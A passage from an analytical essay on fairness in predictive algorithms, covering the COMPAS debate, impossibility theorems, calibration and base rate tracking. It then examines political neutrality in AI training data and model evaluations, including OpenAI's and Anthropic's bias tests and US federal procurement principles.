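The court could raise B's false positive rate to 20 per cent by flagging another 120 people in B who will not reoffend. With the FNR unchanged, B would have 160 false positives and 160 true positives, so its PPV would fall to 50 per cent, while A's would remain at 80 per cent.

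The court could instead lower A's false positive rate to 5 per cent. If it also kept the PPV at 80 per cent, 1 − FNR would have to be 0.2 under the formula, so the tool would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders in A. The court can equalise any two of the three quantities, but not all three.

The conflict shrinks as the tool improves. With a PPV of 95 per cent and an FNR of 5 per cent, the false positive rates would be 5 and 1.25 per cent, a gap of 3.75 percentage points instead of 15. The conflict disappears if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, even if it misses some reoffenders, because PPV is then 100 per cent and FPR is zero in both groups.

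In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If COMPAS had had its overall positive predictive value of 61 per cent and its overall false negative rate of 37 per cent in each group, the false positive rates would have been 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants. So most of the gap that ProPublica found would have remained even if the other two measures had been equal across the groups.

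### The theorem for scores

A similar conflict arises for tools that give scores instead of flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

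Conditions 2 and 3 are the counterpart of equalized odds for scores. By the theorem, a tool can satisfy all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, so

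(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*,

which can be rewritten as

*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

With base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, this gives *x* = 1 − *y* for group A and *x* = (1 − *y*)/4 for group B. Conditions 2 and 3 require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so both equations can hold only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. In that case, everyone who will reoffend has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0.

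If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and the conflict disappears. A tool could then satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, though a judge would learn nothing from that score about any particular defendant.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the groups' base rates are close to equal. The result applies to scores from any source, so a judge who estimated risks by intuition would face the same conflict.

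Demographic parity also conflicts with the other conditions when base rates differ. It requires the two groups to have equal average scores, but calibrated scores have different averages. Conditions 2 and 3 allow equal averages only if reoffenders score no higher on average than non-reoffenders, which would make the scores useless.

### Coins and rooms

The theorem makes unfairness unavoidable only if fairness requires all three conditions. Brian Hedden denies that it does. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, published in 2021, he imagines that everyone receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin has a label with its true chance of landing heads. A program reads the label, reports it as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as the labels would lead one to expect:

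| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

Hedden concludes that the program is perfectly fair because it uses the right information, ignores the rooms and makes the best predictions possible. Yet of the eleven statistical criteria he examines, it satisfies only calibration. If a perfectly fair program can violate a criterion, he argues, then the criterion is not necessary for fairness. The base rates are equal, so Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem does not explain the violations. The error rates differ because the coins in room B are closer to 50–50 and so harder to predict.

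Hedden also argues for calibration. If a score of 0.7 corresponded to a 70 per cent chance in one group and a 50 per cent chance in another, the same score would be evidence of different things depending on a person's group. He thinks this would amount to treating people differently because of their group. He does not claim that calibration is enough for fairness, and he allows that unequal error rates may be evidence that something else is wrong.

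Calibration can require a program to use group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads and every coin in room B a 30 per cent chance. The program can then give calibrated scores only by using which room each person is in. Hedden would rather give up the rule against using group membership than give up calibration.

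Other philosophers doubt that calibration is always necessary for fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring we do not think a lack of calibration implies unfair bias. Suppose an employer requires a degree, and 85 per cent of graduates from one group do the job well, compared with 80 per cent from another. The degree is slightly better evidence about one group, but few people would call the requirement unfair for that reason alone. Loi (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argues that violating calibration is unfair in some cases but not in others.

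The most common objection to Hedden is that nobody suffers injustice for being in room B. *People are not coins* (2022) argues that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what David Gray Grant calls evidentiary unfairness, where disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, such as an address in a wealthy neighbourhood. A poor person who would certainly repay a loan may therefore have no way to show it.

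Hedden replies that his example need not be realistic, because one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a criterion is always necessary. He is right, but Lazar and Stone make a narrower claim, that background injustice can give us reasons to care about unequal accuracy that would not apply "in every logically possible world". On their view, room B's higher error rates could be harmless even if the same rates would be unfair for a mistreated minority. Hedden's example contains no injustice, so it cannot refute this.

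### What a score means for one person

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, attacks the positive argument for calibration. Everyone belongs to many groups, so a score can be calibrated for some of a person's groups and not for others. Suppose a tool gives a score of 8, meant to indicate an 80 per cent chance of some outcome, to equal numbers of people in eight groups. The outcome actually occurs at these rates:

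| | Aged 35 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 80% | 100% |
| Black women | 80% | 60% |
| White men | 100% | 90% |
| White women | 60% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, because the average is 80 per cent for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds alike. But the average is 92.5 per cent for men and 67.5 per cent for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. Her chance is 80 per cent if we group her with white people, 67.5 per cent if we group her with women, and 70 per cent if we group her with 20-year-old white women. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the reference class problem, and calibration by race does not solve it.

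COMPAS scores, for example, were roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica estimated that 61.2 per cent of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 per cent of women.

Computer scientists can calibrate a tool for many groups at once, including combinations such as young white women. Hu accepts that this may make the tool more accurate. But no imperfect tool can be calibrated for every group, because it is always possible to define a group that contains only the people the tool gets wrong.

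Hedden could answer that he asks only whether a tool is unfair to people because of a particular group they belong to, not whether it gives each person a correct score. Hu replies that a tool combines many features, so a statistic about Black defendants cannot show that a particular man got his score because he is Black. This is a good objection to the idea that calibration by race makes a score mean the same thing for any two individuals. But checking calibration can still be useful, because a court that found its scores overstated the risk of Black defendants would have good reason to look for the cause. Hu acknowledges that people who use calibration only as a diagnostic may be untroubled by her argument.

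### Base rate tracking

Benjamin Eva, whose 2022 proposal Hu also discusses, thinks that any difference in how a tool treats two groups needs a matching difference between the groups. He calls his criterion base rate tracking:

average score in A − average score in B = base rate in A − base rate in B.

If 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B reoffend, their average scores should be 30 points apart. Any other gap would overstate or understate the difference between the groups.

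Calibrated tools always satisfy this equation, because their average scores equal the base rates, but uncalibrated tools can too. In one of Eva's examples, a program gives some young and some old drivers a risk score of 5 per cent, although the true risk is 3.75 per cent for the young drivers and 2.5 per cent for the old ones. This disadvantages the old drivers, but among drivers with a score of 10 per cent the errors favour the old, and the two mistakes cancel out. Eva concludes that the program does not systematically favour either age group.

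Hu objects that the program still treats an old driver with good credit worse than a young driver with good credit. The old driver gains nothing when old drivers with bad credit get better scores than they deserve. Eva could answer that he is judging fairness between age groups, which a society may have special reason to protect, and that no tool can avoid all errors within a group.

A tool can also easily satisfy base rate tracking with bad predictions. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 20 per cent, 200 people will reoffend. The tool could give a score of 1 to 200 other people and 0 to everyone else. Its average score would match the base rate, but it would be wrong about 400 people. Base rate tracking is therefore more plausible as one requirement of fairness than as a complete definition.

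Base rate tracking is weaker than calibration, but it still conflicts with equalized odds. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that a tool can satisfy both only in trivial cases. In the notation of Kleinberg and colleagues' proof, if *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the average score in each is *x* + *p*(*y* − *x*), so the averages differ by (*y* − *x*) times the difference in base rates. Base rate tracking therefore requires *y* − *x* to equal 1 whenever the base rates differ. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, this again means perfect prediction.

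Eva has also connected his criterion with individual fairness. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* argues that base rate tracking avoids some basic problems with the distance rule of Dwork and colleagues, and that comparing groups detects bias at least as well as comparing individuals.

### What to believe and what to do

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that Northpointe and ProPublica were measuring different kinds of thing. Equal PPV helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant with a given score. But fairness usually concerns what people do, and the right action also depends on how bad a mistake would be. A juror who is 75 per cent sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial, yet hold him liable if Bill sues for damages. Her belief is the same in both trials, but wrongly convicting John would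 be much worse than wrongly making him pay damages.

Hellman also denies that unequal accuracy is unfair in itself. If an exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's, we would need to know whether its errors raise men's marks, lower them or do both equally before calling it unfair to men.

COMPAS's errors did not balance out in this way. The tool wrongly flagged about three Black defendants for every two Black reoffenders it missed, and about three white defendants for every four white reoffenders it missed. Hellman treats such a difference as a warning sign rather than proof. She thinks it may mean that the data are biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice.

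Her division between belief and action is less sharp than it sounds, because miscalibrated scores can also affect what decision-makers do. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures miscalibration by the gap between two groups' outcomes at the same score, and points out that this gap gives decision-makers an incentive to treat the groups differently. A judge who wanted to detain only people more likely than not to reoffend would have a reason to detain the men COMPAS rated high risk and release the women with the same rating. If the judge instead detained everyone rated high risk, that would include women whose risk was below the judge's threshold.

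Robert Long accepts that wrongly flagged people can complain of a mistake, but he denies that a higher false positive rate in their group shows that their group membership put them at greater risk of error. The rate is an average over everyone in the group who does not reoffend, and it can be higher because more of them have records that suggest a high risk. Two people with identical records would still have the same chance of a wrongful flag. He thinks fairness requires giving equal weight to the costs of errors.

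The cost of an error depends on what happens to the people whom a tool flags. Chouldechova analyses a simple policy in which they receive a longer sentence. The average difference between two groups of people who would not reoffend is

(long sentence − short sentence) × (FPR in one group − FPR in the other).

Suppose a court sentences defendants scored as high risk to 12 months and those scored as low risk to 2 months. At the error rates ProPublica found, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 2.1 months more than white defendants who would not reoffend. If the court instead used the scores to offer job training or drug treatment, Black defendants would get more help at the same error rates. Grant and the legal scholar Sandra Mayson use this contrast to argue that one cannot judge a tool's errors without knowing how the tool is used.

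### Comparing matched people

Fabian Beigang tries to reconcile equal PPV with equalized odds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would apply both measures only to people from the two groups who are alike in every other respect.

Suppose that in each of two groups, A and B, 60 per cent of defendants with long criminal records reoffend, as do 10 per cent of those with short records. Group A has 800 defendants with long records and 200 with short ones, while group B has 200 with long records and 800 with short ones. The base rate of reoffending is therefore 50 per cent in A and 20 per cent in B. A tool that flags everyone with a long record has a PPV of 60 per cent in both groups, but its false positive rate is 64 per cent in A and 10 per cent in B.

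If we match the groups by taking 200 people with long records and 200 with short records from each, both matched groups have a base rate of 35 per cent, a PPV of 60 per cent, a false positive rate of 31 per cent and a false negative rate of 14 per cent. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem does not rule out this result, because matching has made the base rates equal.

This supports Long's point that unequal error rates need not come from treating similar people differently. But it also hides any unfairness in the features used for matching. If police stop people from A more often, some of them have long records because of where officers looked, and comparing them with people from B who have equally long records treats the groups' difference in records as legitimate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would object that having such a record may be part of what it means to belong to A in that society, in which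 case no one in B differs from them only in group membership.

### Is the theorem about fairness?

Green and Hu deny that the impossibility results show fairness to be impossible. They write that treating a conflict between statistics as a conflict within fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Hedden's argument partly supports this view. If fairness does not require equalized odds, then a tool that violates equalized odds to remain calibrated is not necessarily unjust. Someone who thinks fairness requires both equalized odds and calibration will still see a dilemma, and mathematics cannot settle which to give up.

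Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of an algorithm usually have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". For example, judges do not always follow a tool's advice. In a study by Albright, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges departed from bail recommendations more often for Black defendants, demanding cash when the recommendation did not call for it. A tool could satisfy any of the statistical definitions of fairness and still be part of a system that held more Black defendants in jail than their scores would justify.

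Hedden also thinks the best remedy may lie outside the algorithm. He compares the choice to charging drivers for entering a busy city. The charge takes a larger share of a poor driver's income, but the city could keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners instead of designing complicated exemptions. Similarly, a court that cannot equalise COMPAS's error rates without making its scores less reliable for one group can change the sentences. Cutting the longer sentence from 12 months to 4 would reduce the average gap in sentence length between Black and white defendants who would not reoffend from 2.1 months to about 13 days, without changing any score or error rate.

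## What impartiality and neutrality would require

Statistical measures of fairness compare how a model treats groups of people, so they are little help to a developer who wants to be fair to both sides when choosing text about a political dispute. The developer might aim for impartiality, which means deciding by reasons that apply in the same way to everyone concerned, or for neutrality, which means not favouring any side of a stated dispute.

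Suppose a town is divided over a new airport runway, and a web crawl has collected 800 pages that support it and 200 that oppose it. The developer could follow any of four ideals:

1. Leave the data untouched.
2. Apply one rule to every page.
3. Justify the rule without taking a side on the runway.
4. Produce equal effects on both sides.

Applying one rule to every page is closest to the ordinary idea of impartiality, but it does not guarantee good treatment. Joel Feinberg quotes an American football player who said that his coach, Vince Lombardi, treated all the players the same, "like dogs". If so, no player could complain of favouritism, but each could say that he deserved better. Similarly, a developer whose software garbled one sentence in ten on every page would treat supporters and opponents of the runway equally badly.

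### Aim, justification and effect

Political philosophers who debate whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life distinguish neutrality of aim, of justification and of effect. In 1961 the US Supreme Court upheld laws that closed many shops on Sundays. Orthodox Jewish shopkeepers in Philadelphia already closed on Saturdays for religious reasons, so they lost two days' trade a week while their Christian competitors lost one. The laws were not neutral in effect. The Court held that providing a common day of rest was reason enough for them, and this justification was neutral because people of any religion can value rest. Whether the aim was neutral depends on why the legislators passed the laws. If they did so to fill the churches, their aim was not neutral, even though a neutral justification existed.

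John Rawls wrote that a neutral state might be one that does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine", meaning a whole view of life and morality (quoted in Fisher, Appel and colleagues, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, 2025). This is neutrality of aim. Rawls thought a state could not achieve neutrality of effect, because any constitution makes some ways of life easier to maintain than others. Freedom of movement, for example, makes it harder for a strict sect to keep its young people.

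In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz treated neutrality as helping or hindering the parties equally, and rejected it as an ideal for governments. Will Kymlicka replied in 1989 that liberals like Rawls need only neutrality of justification. On this view, a state may give everyone the same freedoms and let some ways of life lose followers, as long as it does not defend its laws by ranking one way of life above another.

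The same distinctions apply to training data. An AI developer who wants the runway could choose a filter because it deletes more of the opponents' pages, then defend it as a way to remove bad spelling. Even if that defence were good, the developer's aim would still be partisan.

### A crawl, a filter and a blocklist

The developer could train on the raw crawl, keep only the pages that a quality filter scores highly, or delete every page that contains a word from a list of slurs. The four ideals give these verdicts:

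| | Raw crawl | Quality filter | Slur blocklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the data untouched | yes, after the crawler's own choices | no | no |
| Apply one rule to every page | yes, if the crawler did | yes | yes, though the list may be lopsided |
| Justify the rule without taking a side on the runway | yes, for a study of the web | yes, if good writing suits the model's purpose | yes, but not without taking a side on slurs |
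| Produce equal effects on both sides | only by luck | only by luck | only by luck |

A crawler cannot visit every page, so its operators must decide how to choose pages. Common Crawl prioritizes sites that are well connected by links, and site owners can tell its crawler to stay away. If a town's airport has a press office and its opponents talk in a private group, the crawl will contain few of the opponents' arguments, even if most of the town agrees with them. A developer who uses the crawl without adjusting it has no partisan aim, but still passes on the advantage of whoever publishes most.

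Suppose 600 of the supporters' pages and 50 of the opponents' pages are professionally written. The filter keeps 80 per cent of professional pages and 20 per cent of the rest, whichever side they take. It therefore keeps 520 pages from supporters and 70 from opponents, and the opponents' share falls from 20 to 12 per cent. A developer could justify this filter for a model that drafts business letters, because that task needs clear prose and doesn't involve the runway. The filter would be hard to justify for a model that summarises what residents think.

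"Equal effects" could mean several things. If the developer wants to keep the same fraction of each side's pages, keeping 280 of the supporters' pages and 70 of the opponents' would achieve that, but the original imbalance would remain. If both sides should have the same number of pages, the developer must delete 730 of the supporters' 800 pages to match the opponents' 70. If both sides should have the same influence on readers, page counts are a poor measure, because one good article may persuade more people than fifty bad ones.

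A blocklist can favour a side through its contents. If it includes only the insults that one side uses against the other, a program can apply it identically to every page and still delete pages only for that side's insults. Even a complete list will delete pages that quote an insult to object to it.

A list of racial slurs to remove from training data isn't neutral between racists and the people they insult if the reason for removing them is that such insults are wrong. A company could avoid that moral claim by saying that customers dislike abusive chatbots. But the same reason would support keeping the slurs if most customers enjoyed insults to a small minority, and most people would rather the company took a side against such insults.

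### The argument that neutrality is impossible

A general argument against neutral datasets runs as follows:

1. Someone has to select the contents of every dataset.
2. Selection requires a standard of relevance or quality.
3. No standard is neutral among all values.
4. So no dataset is neutral among all values.

Selecting at random does not avoid the second premise, because someone still has to decide whether pages or websites should count equally. Suppose the 800 supporting pages come from 40 websites and the 200 opposing pages from 160. If the developer draws pages at random, about 20 per cent will oppose the runway, but if the developer draws websites at random and then takes one page from each, about 80 per cent will.

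Fisher and colleagues go further and conclude that political neutrality is impossible. They argue that the ideal of neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility, and that no point between left and right is neutral, because moderates hold a political position too. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) illustrates the point. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models generate roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues. All the models except Grok usually came out near the middle of Swedish politics. A Swede on the left or right could reasonably call those five models centrist rather than neutral, and the middle of Swedish politics is not the middle in every country.

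The main reply is that people rarely need neutrality among all values. A football referee enforces the rules of football, not rugby, but he can still be neutral between the teams. Similarly, a developer who keeps only pages that cite sources has sided against people who think sources don't matter, but can still be neutral about the runway. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, holds that all AI applications contain value-laden decisions. Even so, a developer can make such decisions and remain neutral about the runway, because both sides may share the values in question.

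The reply fails when the two sides also disagree about the standard. If the runway's opponents distrust the airport's noise measurements, a rule that prefers official sources favours the airport. The developer would then have to find a standard that both sides accept, such as including every measurement whose method is public, or admit to taking a side.

Two further arguments from Fisher and colleagues are weaker. The first is that doing nothing favours the stronger side, which is often true but counts only against neutrality of effect. A country that sells arms to neither side in a war may help the better-armed side win without wanting it to. The second is that nobody can establish whether an act was neutral, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. But courts infer intentions from conduct, and researchers can measure how a text changes readers' opinions. Both methods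 can go wrong, so neutrality is hard to prove, but not impossible.

### Approximating neutrality

Raz wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Fisher and colleagues build on this remark to propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer. A model can refuse, avoid the question by offering related information, present every reasonable view, or label its answer as slanted. Avoiding the question is difficult because related information can suggest an answer. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the model gives the current share, the user may take that as an endorsement.

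Three more apply to a whole system. Under "uniform neutrality", a model gives everyone about the same answer:

*M*(*x*, given *K*) ≈ *M*(*x*, given *L*),

where *x* is the question and *K* and *L* are facts about two different users. Under "reflective neutrality", each user gets a model that shares the user's own leanings. Under "system transparency", developers disclose the system's overall slant. The last approximation is diversity, where different companies' models give different answers and no single slant dominates.

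A recent experiment measured where ChatGPT stands between uniform and reflective neutrality. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 users in five US states asked the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with the program's memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3, favouring the Democrats, to +3, favouring the Republicans. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point. The result is preliminary and the shift is small, but it would be a fault under uniform neutrality and an improvement under reflective neutrality.

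Diversity has a different weakness, which is that a balanced mix of models can still give each user one-sided advice. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in which researchers forced two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok picked the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT picked the Democrat in 97 per cent. If half the voters consulted each model, the recommendations would divide almost evenly between the parties, but each voter would nearly always be given candidates from the same party. OpenAI objected that the test used its interface for developers and did not reflect ChatGPT. The Princeton audit supports this objection, since its judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

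### How two companies test their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both developed ways to score political neutrality. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from a charged liberal version to a charged conservative one. On motherhood, for example, the neutral prompt is "Are young moms happy?", and the charged conservative prompt is a question about why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse.

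Another model grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The grade covers five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side where several are legitimate, and refusing without a good reason. One-sided coverage is not a fault if the user asked for it. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

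OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, the estimate would be consistent with bias in up to one in 100 political responses.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares models' answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains requests for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as defences of Democratic and Republican health policy. A pair counts as even-handed if both answers are equally thorough, engaged and well supported. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama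 4 66.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, so Anthropic checked a sample with GPT-5 as the grader. The two agreed on 92 per cent of pairs, compared with 85 per cent agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. They differed most on Llama 4, in effect over whether an answer that avoids the request counts as neutral. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

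Later Claude models have scored higher. In 2026 Anthropic reported 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 for Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, gives Anthropic's October score for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as 99 per cent. The site also ran 36 prompt pairs of its own, and an outside judge found the two Claude models it tested even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. That is too few pairs to confirm the 99 per cent figure, because a model that was even-handed only 92 per cent of the time would still pass all 36 about once in 20 attempts.

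Open questions can reveal a slant that paired requests miss. A model could write equally good essays for both parties on request, and so pass Anthropic's test, yet mention only one party's arguments when asked an open question. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) of the Washington Post put researchers' questions on disputed policies to several models. Gemini presented both sides in more than 90 per cent of its answers. The model behind ChatGPT gave only right-leaning arguments in just one answer. Wulfsohn (2026), in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*, puts that model's rate of left-leaning bias at 80 per cent. Even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often on average.

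Researchers can also ask readers whether a model's answers seem slanted. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. Because members of both parties saw it, the finding is harder to dismiss as a partisan complaint. But readers may also see a slant in an accurate answer when the facts favor one side.

### The US government's principles

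President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under the first, truth-seeking, models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

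The ban on intentional encoding requires developers to be neutral in their aims. A developer whose model leans left because of the web text it was trained on has not obviously broken the ban, but one who trained the model to lean left has broken it, unless the developer disclosed the slant. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests grade the model's answers, regardless of the developer's intentions. None of the three requires the model to have a neutral effect on what users come to believe.

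One of the order's examples is a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. If nothing else distinguished the requests, the model did not apply the same rule to everyone. The order's definition of DEI is harder to defend as neutral. It includes racial discrimination and the distortion of facts, which few people would defend, but also the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether past discrimination still limits a group's access to loans is partly a factual question, so a rule that classes one possible answer as dogma is not neutral. A defender could reply that the order forbids manipulating answers but does not forbid mentioning these concepts, and that it names DEI because of real failures such as Google's historical images.

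The White House budget office dropped the words "such as DEI" when it restated the principles in December 2025. Its guidance, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Vendors must give users a way to report violations and supply basic documents, including a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests. The guidance mentions tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics, but it sets no passing score. It will expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

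Agencies have since put the principles into practice in different ways. In a May letter, the Department of Energy (2026) treats them as mandatory in all new orders for language models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, changed its approach between drafts. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June version required contractors to "ensure" compliance and listed the selection of training data among the ways ideology might enter a model.

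The final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately. But the government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", so vendors must guess what would fail. The clause takes effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). In a memo dated the next day, the Pentagon called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied contract templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

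### A prompt that divides the definitions

The researchers who compared Grok with GPT asked whom to vote for and added "Name one candidate". Anthropic's method needs a pair, so suppose that a Democrat and a Republican each send this prompt and mention their party. Applied as written, the three definitions would probably give these verdicts:

| Answer | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's paired test | The July 2025 order |
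|---|---|---|---|
| Names the Democrat to both users | fault: the model's own political opinion | fails if only the Democrat gets help for their side | allowed, since the user asked for a judgment |
| Names the candidate of each user's party | fault, for the same reason | could pass | allowed, for the same reason |
| Refuses both users | fault, unless the model has a good reason | counts as a refusal | no rule against it |
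| Compares the candidates without choosing | passes | passes if both comparisons are equally full | allowed |

A model that flattered every user could do well on paired prompts, although Anthropic's broader guidelines discourage taking sides. All three definitions accept a balanced comparison, but it is the one helpful answer the user has expressly ruled out. Whether a model should respect that instruction depends on how one weighs the user's freedom to ask for a recommendation against the danger of one company advising millions of voters.

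### False balance

Giving two sides equal space can mislead readers when the evidence mostly supports one of them. Suppose that 95 of 100 good studies find that night flights disturb sleep and five do not. If a model gives each side one paragraph, a reader may conclude that scientists are evenly divided. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism". Studies of sleep cannot settle whether quiet nights matter more than new jobs, so a good answer could report the finding on sleep plainly and then present both views on the trade-off.

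OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, and Anthropic asks for multiple perspectives where people lack an empirical or moral consensus. Someone must therefore decide which questions are open before grading starts. Anthropic also measures how often a model acknowledges opposing arguments, which Claude Opus 4.1 did in 46 per cent of responses. A higher rate is not always better, since adding a caveat to a well-established fact can create false balance.

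*Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* treats a disagreement as reasonable if it would survive flawless reasoning, which suggests one way to decide which disputes call for neutrality. By this standard, the paper argues, a government may have schools teach evolution and may impose some vaccine mandates, but may not require people to keep the Sabbath. It is a better standard than counting supporters, since a popular view can rest on a mistake. But people who oppose vaccine mandates will say that their reasoning is sound, and a developer who rules against them may be wrong.

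A rule about accuracy can also affect the sides unequally without favouring either. Suppose the developer deletes pages with false noise figures, and finds them on 80 of the 800 supporting pages and 60 of the 200 opposing ones. The opponents lose 30 per cent of their pages and the supporters 10 per cent. If the opponents really did make mistakes more often, restoring their pages for balance would teach the model falsehoods.

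### An impartial data builder

The developer needs an ideal that allows for unequal effects but still rules out favouritism. On one account, a person who builds a dataset is impartial about a dispute if they meet four conditions:

1. They state the standard they use.
2. They apply it symmetrically.
3. They would keep it if the slant were reversed.
4. They revise it on evidence.

Outsiders can check the first condition if the builder publishes the rule, its purpose and the dispute it is meant to be neutral about. A rule such as "We keep pages that give a source for their factual claims, because the model will answer factual questions" is specific enough for others to apply and criticise, while "We keep high-quality pages" is too vague.

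To check for symmetry, the builder could take 1,000 pages about the runway and write a copy of each that argues the opposite side in the same style and with equally good sources. Suppose the filter treats both versions alike in 960 pairs, deletes only the version against the runway in 30, and deletes only the version in favour in 10. If the side argued had no effect on the filter, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 450 tests, so the builder should look for a cause.

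The third condition concerns the builder's aim. The quality filter cut the opponents' share from 20 to 12 per cent, and the builder meets the condition only if they would also have accepted a filter that cut the supporters' share instead. A colleague can test this by labelling the results "side 1" and "side 2" and asking the builder to keep or change the filter before learning which is which. Past decisions are also evidence. A builder who made exceptions in eight of the ten cases where a rule hurt supporters, but in only one of the ten where it hurt opponents, probably would not have kept the rule if its slant had been reversed. For the July order to meet the same condition, the people who issued it would have to accept a later administration using the same wording but naming their own beliefs as the example of dogma.

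To meet the fourth condition, the builder should decide in advance what result would change the rule. Suppose they promise to revise the filter if more than 10 per cent of the deleted pages meet their own standard. They then check a random sample of 200 deleted pages and find that 50 meet it. The estimate is 25 per cent, with a standard error of 3 points, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the gap. A builder who keeps the filter anyway is no longer making an honest mistake. Much the same would be true of Solomon if he had kept his belief after meeting enough capable women.

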